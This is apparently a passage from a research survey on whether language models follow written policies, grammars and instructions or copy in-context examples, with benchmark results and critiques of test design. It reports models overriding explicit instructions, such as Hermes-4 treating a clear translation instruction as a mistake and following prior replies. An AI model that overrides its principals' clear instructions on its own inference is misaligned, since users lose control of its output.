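Shaw and colleagues suspected that this comparison was unfair to grammars. If the test sentences resemble the examples in the book, the examples are enough, but in a new domain a model might need the rules to generalize. They tested this with Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers and few digital resources. Native speakers translated 1,000 general sentences and 1,000 sentences about health and humanitarian aid, which shared less vocabulary with the grammar.

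The results didn't support the suspicion. Example sentences remained the most useful resource, according to both automatic scores and human evaluators. The grammar was better than no help, but it didn't work well on its own.

Testing on a new domain made sense because a rule should help most where the examples don't cover the case. But a new domain mainly brings new words, and the researchers supplied those in a glossary. A sentence about sanitation needs the same verb endings as one about farming, and the examples show those endings. A better test would use sentences that need a construction the grammar explains but never illustrates.

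Models may also be given the right rules but be unable to apply them to a particular sentence. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning over Grammar* with Xibe, a language of northwest China, and Chintang, a language of Nepal. One prompt listed the dictionary entries and grammar rules relevant to the sentence. The other presented the same rules as a step-by-step analysis with blanks for the model to fill in, combining words into phrases and phrases into a sentence.

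The analysis helped most of the models that Pei and colleagues tested. For Chintang, it raised one small Gemma 4 model's overlap score by almost 12 points, and it raised the quality rating of a small Qwen3 model's translations by 23 points out of 100. The gains for Xibe were smaller. The steps came from sentence diagrams that linguists had already made, so some of the gain may come from the extra information about which words belonged together. When the team trained models to write such analyses themselves, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong, and their translations improved less.

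### Translating from rules alone

In April 2026, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, replied directly to Aycock and colleagues. They removed the examples altogether and replaced the natural languages with invented ones. The prompt contained a formal grammar that defines two languages at once, and each rule has one version for each language. One of their grammars includes rules that amount to these:

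- sentence → ⟨subject predicate, predicate subject⟩
- predicate → ⟨verb object, object verb⟩
- name → ⟨sirlob, zatpuj⟩
- name → ⟨livhuj, vacfaq⟩
- verb → ⟨rofxew, tuvrol⟩

The model had to translate "sirlob rofxew livhuj" from the first language into the second:

1. The subject is "sirlob", the verb is "rofxew" and the object is "livhuj".
2. In the second language the predicate comes before the subject, and within the predicate the object comes before the verb. The order is therefore object, verb, subject.
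3. Replacing each word gives "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj".

A model can copy individual words from the grammar, but it has no translated sentence to copy. Because the vocabulary is invented, it could not translate without the grammar. A high score is therefore good evidence that it used the written rules.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were almost always exactly right with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. The grammars ranged from 25 to almost 10,000 rules, and most of the rules in the larger ones were vocabulary. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew, and less steeply as the sentences got longer. Models handled sentences of under ten words, but accuracy was clearly lower above 20 words.

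The word order of the second language made almost no difference to how well GPT-5 translated. If it had only replaced each word, it would have done well only when both languages used the same order, so it must have applied the ordering rules too. Its most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, omitting words and leaving words untranslated.

The writing system affected accuracy much more. Accuracy was highest for the Latin alphabet, lower for Cyrillic and lower still for Hebrew. When the second language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks, GPT-5 got no sentence exactly right, even with a small grammar. The kinds of rules were the same for every script, so these failures are weak evidence about whether the model can follow rules. It had trouble writing out the answer, much as some models had trouble with ordinary Quechua spelling in the test with made-up endings.

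Petty and colleagues also found that overlap scores, the kind used for Kalamang, made translations look much better than they were. A translation with one wrong ending still has most of its characters right, so its score can depend mostly on vocabulary and only slightly on the grammar that a rule would supply.

These results refute the claim that language models can't translate from a written grammar. They don't contradict the Kalamang ablation, which compared a grammar plus examples with examples alone. Petty and colleagues included no examples, so their study doesn't test whether rules add anything to examples. The two studies also used different models and different kinds of rules. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than a year after Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it worked from a complete formal grammar, whereas Gemini worked from a linguist's prose.

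### RELIC: judging strings from a grammar

Two of the same researchers also worked on *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues), a simpler test of rules without examples. The prompt contains a formal grammar for one language and a string of symbols, and the model has to say whether the grammar can produce the string. For example, if the grammar defines a sentence as A followed by B, with A as "t43 t51" and B as "t66 t72", then "t43 t51 t66 t72" belongs to the language and "t51 t43 t66 t72" doesn't.

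Petty and colleagues deliberately left out labeled examples. With examples, a model might notice that certain symbols tend to appear together in valid strings and raise its score without applying the grammar. The benchmark has 200 random grammars, each with fewer than 500 rules for combining parts, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing gives 50%, and the overall results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
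|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 48.7% |

Two other small open models also scored just below 50%. These averages combine easy and hard cases. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but accuracy fell steadily with each doubling of the number of combining rules. As that number approached 500, every model did no better than guessing. Accuracy also dropped quickly as strings grew longer, with the turning point between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

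With standard methods, the work grows in proportion to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. A model that followed the rules would have to reason for longer when there were more rules or longer strings. Instead, the amount of reasoning peaked early, at roughly a tenth of what the settings allowed, and then declined.

The researchers had GPT-5 classify each attempt by the three GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible. On short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the grammar. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed from features such as the string's length. One model correctly rejected a string, but its reason was that the string lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

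Removing the examples rules out copying an answer, but not other shortcuts. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini answered "yes" to nearly all strings of 50 symbols, while GPT-4.1 usually answered "no". The invalid strings were random sequences, which are easier to reject than strings made invalid by one small change.

The OpenAI models in this test date from spring 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The scores also don't directly predict how well a model would apply a company policy. To judge a long string, a model may have to try many combinations of rules, whereas most refund requests need only two checks. A model that succeeds with a few rules and a simple case may still fail with hundreds of rules and a complicated one.

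### Moderating posts by instructions or by examples

For content moderation, platforms have both long written policies and large archives of past decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared how well the two guide language models that can also read images. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and labeled them by hand according to its policy.

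In the instruction condition, the prompt contained short descriptions of labels such as "threat" and "rude". The researchers then added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules on what each label covers, or both. In the example condition, the prompt contained the label descriptions, ten past moderation decisions for each label, and ten safe posts.

On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did about as well with typical examples of each label (0.59) as with the full policy (0.60). These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of flagged posts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe posts that the model flags. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Gemma 4 did somewhat better with the policy (0.52) than with the examples (0.47). Only 2.7% of the posts were unsafe, or about 27, so changing a few decisions could reverse these small differences.

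The study is only a partial ablation because every prompt contained the label descriptions, so no condition was without rules. The researchers also never combined the detailed policy with the examples, partly because the examples took up so much space. The study shows that instructions and examples can substitute for each other about equally well, but not whether adding one to the other helps.

One result hints that models judge a post by its similarity to the examples. Performance fell when the researchers replaced typical examples with the past posts most similar to the one under review, because the models flagged too much. These similar examples included up to nine times as many flagged posts as safe ones, and the safe ones came from organizations such as news outlets and universities. An ordinary user's harmless post may well have resembled the flagged examples more closely than the safe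 ones. A model that generalized by similarity would then flag it, though other explanations are possible.

### When decisions stay the same as the policy grows

Majumdar and colleagues also checked whether each decision changed as the policy text became more detailed. On the random posts, 95% of Gemma 4's decisions about whether to flag a post were the same at every level of detail, as were 96% of the decisions by Qwen3.5, another open model. The researchers regard this as a sign of consistency.

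The short label descriptions may already have conveyed what the policy required, and the details may have settled only the borderline cases. But a model that ignored the policy and relied on its own sense of what is offensive would also give stable answers, so we can't tell from stability alone which happened.

The figure is also high because nearly all the posts are harmless. Suppose a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts when given only the label descriptions, and drops 40 of those flags when given the full policy. Its decisions are unchanged on 96% of the posts. A more informative figure would be the share of decisions that changed among posts flagged at least once, which is 50% here.

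Other results in the study suggest that the models weren't completely indifferent to the instructions. More detailed instructions roughly halved the rate of flagging and improved F1 by up to 25%. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the 1,198 words of detailed rules helped more than the 1,574 words of reasons behind the policy. But the study had no control with irrelevant text, so a longer prompt might still have made the models more cautious whatever it contained.

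All of these prompts describe the same policy in more or less detail, so the correct label for each post never changes. To tell whether a model understands the policy or ignores it, a tester needs to rewrite the policy so that the correct label reverses.

### Moderating by similarity on purpose

So far, generalizing from similar examples has counted as a shortcut. Some designers choose it deliberately. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe a moderation system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that reads no written policy when it makes a decision. It works like this:

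1. A language model condenses a post into its topic, its main claim, its type of expression and the original phrases most likely to matter.
2. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of posts that human moderators have labeled.
3. Each of these cases votes for its own label, provided that it is similar enough to the new post. Cases with subtler signs of risk require a closer match.
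4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human.

When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases without changing the models. The researchers tested this with 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which experts sorted into four levels of risk. They then added exemptions, such as one for factual discussion of a single person that doesn't generalize to a whole gender. The exemptions changed the labels of 20% of the posts.

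Averaged over the four levels, the system found 83.9% of the posts before the change and 82.8% afterwards. A rival system that combined a trained classifier with retrieved examples fell from 78.6% to 66.1%. The comparison after the change may be unfair, because it isn't clear that the rival systems received the new exemptions in writing. But the system that voted by similarity clearly kept up with the revised labels.

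If the aim is only to reach the right decisions, similarity is enough as long as the library covers the kinds of posts that arrive, its labels are current, and posts that deserve different decisions look different to the system. The summary in the first step helps with the last condition because it keeps the features that usually matter and discards much of the rest. This brings the method closer to a rule, which also decides by a few features. A library also lets a moderator look up the cases behind a decision and correct a wrong label.

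The experiments by Lu and colleagues also show what happens when the conditions fail. They measured F1 averaged over the four levels and expressed as a percentage:

| Case library | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 40,000 cases, evenly divided among the labels | 83.8 |
| 1,000 cases | 64.0 |
| 40,000 cases, most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest | 69.3 |
| 40,000 cases, three-quarters of them near-duplicates of others | 69.5 |

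The policy is the same in all of these rows. A system that applied a written rule wouldn't need thousands of precedents or favor a label because the library contained more cases of it.

Similarity is also a poor guide when a small difference decides the case. For the online shop, requests on day 21 and day 22 are almost identical, but the policy requires opposite answers. Getting both right from a library would require many cases on each side of the limit and a measure of similarity that gave great weight to the exact day.

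Human judges who reason from precedents can handle such differences by asking why the earlier case came out as it did. CaseLaw stores a reason with each case for people who audit the decisions, but the reasons don't affect the vote. The written policy still matters, because moderators use it to label the cases. In the experiment, the new exemptions probably meant relabeling about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases. People had to work out how the exemptions applied to each of those cases before the system could reflect them.

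## When the written rule and the examples disagree

An ablation estimates how much the rule and the examples each contribute when they agree. In a conflict test, the tester states a rule, adds examples that break it, and checks which of them the next answer follows. Suppose the shop's prompt contains the refund policy with its 21-day limit, followed by full-price requests on days 12, 15 and 18, all refused. For a full-price request on day 14, the policy requires a refund, but the examples suggest a refusal.

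The tester can then vary the number of contradicting examples to find the point at which the model switches from following the rule to copying the examples. Adding examples also moves the rule further from the question, so the tester should run equally long prompts whose examples obey the rule as a control. The model should also not favor either answer by default. A model that treats 30 days as the normal limit would grant the refund on day 14 even without the policy, which would make the policy look more influential than it is.

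### From the instruction to the pattern

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, ran this kind of test on 13 models. In the simplest version, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". Factual questions follow, such as who wrote a certain novel, each already answered with "EU". The researchers wrote these answers, but they appear in the conversation as the model's own earlier replies. The model then has to answer a new question.

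They used 12 values for the number of contradicting replies, from 1 to 50, with 35 sets of questions at each value. Five instructions asked for a fixed phrase, like "USA". Another eight asked for a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. Three follow-up instructions brought the total to 16. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all 12 values, and the number of contradicting replies at which that rate first fell to 50% or below:

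| Model | Fixed phrase: followed | Fell to 50% at | Task: followed | Fell to 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |

The 13 models averaged 27% for fixed phrases and 43% for tasks. With fixed phrases, nine models fell to 50% or below by the third contradicting reply.

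These averages depend on which numbers of contradicting replies the researchers chose to test. Six of the 12 numbers are 8 or less, so a model that always obeyed the instruction after up to 8 contradicting replies, and never after more, would score 50%. The point of change can mislead too, because it suggests a sudden switch. On the tasks, GPT-5.2 stayed above 50% until it had seen 43 contradicting replies, longer than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but its average was lower. It must have broken the instruction in at least about a third of the trials before it reached that point.

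The content of the instruction also matters. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when told to say that the earth is round or that it loves being helpful, and 6% of the time when told to say the opposite. Its average of 49% is far from both rates. The "USA" instruction is the cleanest test of the five, because a model's prior presumably favors neither answer.

With fixed phrases, models' rates of instruction following did not correlate significantly with their scores on a science benchmark or an instruction-following benchmark. Training OLMo 3.1 32B on people's or models' preferences between answers raised its average rate of instruction following from 4% to 11% for fixed phrases and from 4% to 22% for tasks. A later stage of reinforcement learning brought no further improvement.

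Reasoning before answering helped much more. It raised GPT-5.2's rate for fixed phrases from 17% to 64% and Hermes-4's from 2% to 68%. The main results give 10%, not 17%, for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. But in one case, Hermes-4 pointed out the conflict, wrote that its response should be "USA", and then answered "EU".

Asking models what they will do can't replace testing them. When Camassa and Shiller asked just before the final question, Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time, but it followed it 93% of the time. Asking for a prediction also changed how often some models followed the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2 rose from 10% to 33%.

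### Why short answers are more vulnerable

Unlike the fixed phrases, the tasks require the model to use the question, and its earlier replies vary. Camassa and Shiller used follow-up instructions to separate these differences. One instruction was to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", when the model's earlier replies were all "economics". This requires reading the question, but the answer is a single word. The other two were to write a few sentences about a random animal or a random place, whatever the question was.

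| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Random facts about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Random facts about places | 42% | 79% | 51% |

Gemma and GPT-5.2 followed the written instruction more often when the example replies varied, but reading the question made little difference. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern. The classification result is the relevant one for most policies, because the decision is often a single word such as "refund" or "refuse".

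Experiments by Yan and colleagues suggest why models tend so strongly to repeat short answers that recur in a prompt. The researchers repeated patterns in which only two tokens stayed the same and everything else was random. The more often the two tokens had occurred together, the more probable the later one became after the earlier one. Within several repetitions, its probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 when the tokens were adjacent and to about 0.2 when they were apart. In a log of refund decisions, "Decision:" and "refuse" form such a pair. In Wikipedia's text, too, a word that has already appeared several times in a passage is more likely to appear again, so a model that learns to predict such text will learn to predict repetition.

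### One sentence can reverse a definition

A single contradiction can have an effect. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct a new meaning for a word, inserted one sentence and then asked the model to fill in a blank. They used 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words and illustrate the design with "mouse" and "letter".

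If "letter" now means "mouse", the right way to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ___" is "letter". The instruction worked when no sentence came in between. On average, it raised the probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. The effect of an inserted sentence depended on how it related to the instruction:

| Instruction | Inserted sentence | Blank | Effect of the sentence |
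|---|---|---|---|
| "letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | The cat chased the tiny gray ___ | almost none, "letter" still preferred |
| "mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | She mailed the ___ | preference moves from "mouse" to "letter" |
| "letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | The cat chased the tiny gray ___ | preference moves from "letter" to "mouse" |
| "mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | She mailed the ___ | "mouse" less probable, but no reversal |

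Without a redefinition, the sentences had little effect, so the reversals come from the combination of sentence and instruction. A preference for words the model has just read could explain both reversals, but not the last row, where the sentence repeats "mouse" and "mouse" becomes less probable. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model treats the instruction as evidence, which later text can revise.

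They tested only one model, an older one, and measured its next word without letting it reason. The instruction was also about how to interpret a word, while the test measured which word the model would produce, so a model could interpret "letter" as instructed and still be more likely to write "mouse".

### One wrong example out of four

Examples can also contradict each other. A shop that updates its policy might replace most of its examples and overlook one. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied this case with four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, a question mark stands for an unknown operation:

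- 8 ? 6 = 14
- 3 ? 5 = 8
- 7 ? 2 = 5
- 9 ? 4 = 13

Three of the examples show addition and one shows subtraction. For 6 ? 3, the majority rule gives 9 and the minority rule gives 3. In a second task, invented words stand for colors and objects, and one example gives the wrong color. With four consistent examples, the models answered 82% to 99% of the questions correctly.

A single wrong example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy still fell when seven correct examples accompanied the wrong one, and the size of the drop varied with the wrong example's position. When the wrong example turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, the new answer followed that example's rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. A model picking at random between the two possible wrong operations would have matched that rule about half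 the time, so the wrong example led the models toward its own rule as well as causing errors.

Jiao and colleagues then used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a piece of information in a network's internal activity. With one wrong example, the probes detected both rules, most clearly from the early to the middle layers. The models strongly favored particular answers only in the last layers. In one model's final layer, the wrong example lowered the probability of the correct rule from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the minority rule from 0 to 0.22.

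The probes can detect both rules even when the model makes no error, because the researchers trained each probe to tell whether a rule appeared anywhere in the examples, and both rules did. Probes also can't show that the model uses what they detect. Disabling attention heads gives more direct evidence. When the researchers disabled a few heads that seemed to spread the conflict or yield to it, accuracy improved by up to 11% in relative terms, while disabling random heads lowered it. For Qwen3-4B, the improvement was only about 2%.

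These prompts contain no written rule, and Jiao and colleagues assume that the model should follow the majority of the examples. That is reasonable here because the prompt defines the question mark as a single operation. It would be less reasonable for refund decisions, where one unusual decision might reflect an exception that didn't apply to the other cases.

### Applying a rule where it has no authority

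A model can make the reverse error and apply a rule it learned from the examples where that rule doesn't apply. Suppose an employee pastes in another shop's refund decisions for comparison, and the model starts using that shop's refund limit.

*When Context Misleads* introduces a test of this error called FakeContext-Bench. It has 3,500 items based on 700 false theories in seven fields, from physics to history. In one item, the user presents a personal law of mechanics, that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, and works three problems with it. The user then asks for the "actual average net force" on a 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 meters per second in 3 seconds:

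- The user's law gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons.
- Real physics uses the change in velocity, so the answer is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons.

Every item has two such reference answers, and they always differ. If *N*_R is the number of responses that match the real-world answer and *N*_C the number that match the demonstrated rule, then

Reality Rate = *N*_R / (*N*_R + *N*_C)

Responses that match neither answer don't count. The results for six models from 2026 were:

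| Model | Real-world answer | Demonstrated rule | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 13.6% |

The worked problems had more influence than the user's statement of the theory. In the Qwen3 base models, removing the problems raised the Reality Rate by an average of 30 points, and removing only the statement raised it by 7.5. As model size increased from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the Reality Rate fell from 28% to 24%, while accuracy on ICLEval, the benchmark of copying and rule learning, rose from 45% to 72%.

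The Reality Rate leaves out answers that match neither the real-world answer nor the demonstrated rule, so it can fall without any loss of correct answers. After one kind of further training on tasks with examples, Qwen3-4B gave the real-world answer 20.3% of the time, almost the same as before (20.6%). But its Reality Rate fell from 27.7% to 22.9%, because many answers that had matched neither now matched the demonstrated rule. The automatic scorer also slightly undercounts real-world answers. Human annotators checked 100 responses that mentioned both answers and judged that 54 settled on the real-world one. The scorer counted seven of those 54 as following the demonstrated rule and made no mistakes of the opposite kind.

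It's unclear whether the real-world answer should always count as correct. The word "actual" favors 8 newtons, and believing in a law doesn't make it true. But the user also says that the law applies to real objects, works three problems with it and then sets a fourth in the same format, so they may just want to see the law applied. A helpful reply might give both numbers and explain the difference, but the scoring has no category for that.

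A shop has the authority to set its own refund limit, so a model should use the shop's 21 days instead of its default of 30. A customer has no such authority over physics, so the model shouldn't let a customer's theory override mechanics. Training that only strengthens reliance on examples can make a model better at the first task and worse at the second. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, its ICLEval score rose from 72% to 77% and its Reality Rate fell from 24% to 8%.

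They then trained models on matched pairs of prompts whose wording indicated whether the demonstrated rule applied to the question. This raised Llama 3.1-8B's Reality Rate from 20.5% to 43.3% and improved its ICLEval score, but left Qwen3-4B's Reality Rate almost unchanged. At least some models can evidently learn to recognize when a rule applies without getting worse at learning rules.

### Should the written rule win?

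In a conflict test, the rule and the examples require different answers. Calling a model noncompliant for following the examples assumes that the rule should take priority. That assumption needs a defense, because people often use examples to work out what a badly worded rule means.

Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds "within 21 days", and the log records that the manager granted them on days 24, 26 and 28 and refused one on day 33. A new employee could reasonably conclude that the manager counts working days, since 21 working days take at least 29 calendar days. Refunding a purchase on day 26 would then follow the policy. But if the shop had shortened its limit from 30 to 21 days last week, and all the logged decisions came before the change, the employee should refuse. The policy and the examples are the same in both cases, so the employee can't tell from them alone which answer is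 correct.

Later remarks can change an instruction. In an example from Goworek and Dubossarsky, someone says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left, and the listener may understand that the plan has changed. Models sometimes reason this way too. In a test by Camassa and Shiller, Hermes-4 was instructed to translate into Russian but was shown 43 earlier replies in French. It inferred that the instruction was probably a mistake and that the examples showed what the user wanted. The user had continued through all 43 replies without objecting.

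This defense works best when the examples fit a possible reading of the rule. For example, "within 21 days" could refer to working days, whereas no reading of "Russian" includes French. Hermes-4 overrode a clear instruction as a suspected error, which needs much stronger evidence than interpreting an unclear one.

The gradual shift toward the examples doesn't show whether a model is copying or interpreting. A sensible reader would also ignore one odd reply and take fifty more seriously. Two other results are more informative:

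- *The effect of format.* GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 10% of the time when the replies were a fixed phrase and 79% to 94% of the time when they were varied facts. A reader who was working out the user's intentions would have little reason to treat these cases so differently.
- *The effect of a warning.* In a smaller experiment with six models, Camassa and Shiller said in the instruction that they had forced the earlier replies and would stop doing so at some point. The replies were then no longer evidence of what the user wanted. Gemma-3 12B's rate of following the instruction rose from 14% to 54%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose only from 7% to 11%. Llama 3.3's fell from 100% to 52%, possibly by chance, since there were only 15 trials at each length.

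Interpretation may explain part of the shift in some models, but copying better explains much of it. The assumption that the rule should win is therefore often right in these experiments, but not in general.

### Stating an order of precedence

To call an answer a violation, a tester needs an order of precedence among the sources. Some developers publish one. *Control Illusion* (2025) notes that OpenAI's 2024 guidelines for its models rank a developer's messages above a user's. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) includes a rule set in which one rule covers conflicts between the others, putting the user's explicit instructions first and safety and legal rules next.

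*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow such an order of priority among instructions. System messages, which developers usually write, come first, followed by user messages, the conversation history and the output of tools. The same tasks appear in three settings: with all the instructions in one message, with instructions from several sources that agree, and with instructions that conflict. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 92%, 91% and 70% in these settings, respectively. Its high scores in the first two show that the difficulty of the tasks doesn't explain the drop in the third.

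Ranking the sources doesn't settle a conflict between the shop's policy and its examples if both are in the system message, because they have the same rank. The model's answer can then depend on which comes first. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open models and found that when two lines in one message conflicted, the models followed the earlier one 72% to 95% of the time. If the policy always comes before the examples, a model that favors whatever comes first will seem to be following the policy. A tester should therefore also run the prompt with the examples first.

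The order of precedence should also cover replies that follow neither source. For example, a model might point out the conflict and ask which answer the shop wants. Zhang and colleagues discourage this because it treats both instructions as equally important, but *ConInstruct* (2025) counts it as desirable, so the two tests would score the same reply differently. Such replies are rare without prompting; Laddha and colleagues found signs of them in at most 3% of the relevant responses. However, *ConInstruct* reports that models prompted for such replies also ask for clarification when nothing conflicts.

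If the prompt doesn't say whether the rule or the examples take priority, a conflict test measures which has more influence on the model, but not whether the model complies. The shop could state the priority in one sentence. If the prompt says that the policy overrides past decisions, the model should refuse the request on day 26. If it says that past decisions show how to read the policy, the model should grant the same request. A model that only copies the log will grant the refund either way.

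## Keeping the case and changing the policy

In a policy swap, the tester keeps the request and examples the same, replaces the policy with one that requires the opposite answer, and checks whether the model's answer changes. A model that copies an example or relies on habit will give the same answer both times because it doesn't use the policy. The tester doesn't have to decide whether the rule or the examples should take precedence.

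Suppose the tester writes a second policy for the shop that differs from the first only in allowing returns for 30 days instead of 21. Ten customers ask to return full-price purchases between day 22 and day 30. The model should refuse all ten requests under the 21-day policy and grant all ten refunds under the 30-day policy. Average accuracy is the share of the 20 answers that are right. Paired accuracy is the share of the ten requests that the model gets right under both policies.

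| Model | Right under 21 days | Right under 30 days | Average accuracy | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the policy and refunds everything | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | about 5 of 10 | about 5 of 10 | about 50% | about 25% |
| Applies the policy to six requests and refunds the other four regardless | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% | 60% |
| Always applies the policy | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

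A model that ignores the policy gets exactly one of the two answers right for every request, so its paired accuracy is zero. An average accuracy of 80% means four wrong answers out of 20. If they fall on four different requests, paired accuracy is 60%, and if they fall on only two requests, it is 80%. In general, a model with an average accuracy of *a*, where *a* is at least 0.5, has a paired accuracy between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. The score also works with more than two policies, such as the three versions of each rule in ICLWorld, a benchmark covered in the next section.

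The examples in the prompt have to stay the same for both policies. The shop's three examples allow this because they fit both a 30-day and a 21-day limit. If the tester rewrote them to match each policy, a model could pass by copying the new examples.

The test also needs some requests whose correct answer is the same under both policies. With only the ten requests above, a model could score 100% by refusing everything when the policy seems strict and refunding everything when it seems generous. Adding a request from day 10, which qualifies for a refund under both policies, and one from day 45, which qualifies under neither, would expose this.

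### Editing a clause, a fact or a detail

A tester can also keep the policy and edit the request. These edits test different things:

| Edit | Example | Correct answers | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clause that matters | The limit changes from 21 to 30 days, for a request on day 25 | refuse, then refund | The answer doesn't depend on the policy |
| A fact that matters | The request moves from day 25 to day 15, under the 21-day limit | refuse, then refund | The model doesn't connect the fact to the policy |
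| A detail that doesn't matter | Headphones become a keyboard, on day 25, under the 21-day limit | refuse both times | The answer depends on something the policy ignores |

Editing a fact gives weaker evidence of rule following than editing a clause. If the request moved from day 18 to day 38, a model that applies a 30-day limit out of habit would pass. A model that copies might also pass, because the edited request could resemble a different example. An edit rules out the habit only if it crosses the policy's limit but not the 30-day limit, as the move from day 25 to day 15 does.

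Irrelevant edits are a necessary control because a model that changed its answer whenever any word changed would respond to every relevant edit and still be useless to the shop.

### The same image under different rules

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) applies the policy swap to guardrails, models that decide whether a platform should block an image. Its benchmark pairs 265 images with an average of 7.55 prompts each, for a total of 2,000. Every prompt contains seven policies, one for each category of risk, such as violence or privacy, and the model should block the image if any of them forbids it. For example, a selfie is acceptable under a policy for sharing photos on social media, which allows recognizable faces, but not under a policy for street-view maps, which blocks them.

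The benchmark's paired measure, the Policy Shift Score, groups prompts that share an image and a risk category. Within each group, it pairs every two prompts that have opposite correct answers, and the model gets a pair right only if it answers both prompts correctly. Suppose one policy allows an image and two block it, which makes two pairs. A model that allows the image under the first policy but blocks it under only one of the other two gets one pair right and scores 50% for the group. The final score is the average over all groups.

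The table shows some of the results, averaged over the two halves of the benchmark:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B without reasoning | 60.2 | 48.1 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B with reasoning | 67.2 | 52.4 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
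| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | not reported |

The two small models at the top have better F1 scores than GPT-5.4 but almost never change their decision correctly. About half of the prompts call for blocking, so a model that blocked every image would have an F1 of about 67 and a Policy Shift Score of zero. Qwen2.5-VL-3B comes close to this on the half of the benchmark with more familiar policies, with an F1 of 65.9 and a Policy Shift Score of 2.0.

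Human reviewers were right 88% of the time on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other. They came from an internal audit rather than the public. Without a paired score for the reviewers, we can't say exactly how far the models are behind them. The comparison also omits the strongest models of late 2026.

The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, on the same kind of policies, but its results on one privacy policy suggest that it learned less than its high score implies. This policy is for a bank's identity checks, and it reverses the usual logic by blocking every image that does *not* show an identity document or bank card. It is the only privacy policy in the half of the benchmark with new policies, where PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right on 15.3% of the privacy items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17.3%, GPT-5.4 on 51.3% and Gemini 3 Flash on 92.0%.

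A model that had only learned which risks each policy permits would fail in this way, because it would detect no risk in a landscape photo. The failure may hardly affect the Policy Shift Score. There is only one new privacy policy, so the same image can't be acceptable under one and forbidden under another, and these items probably form few or no pairs.
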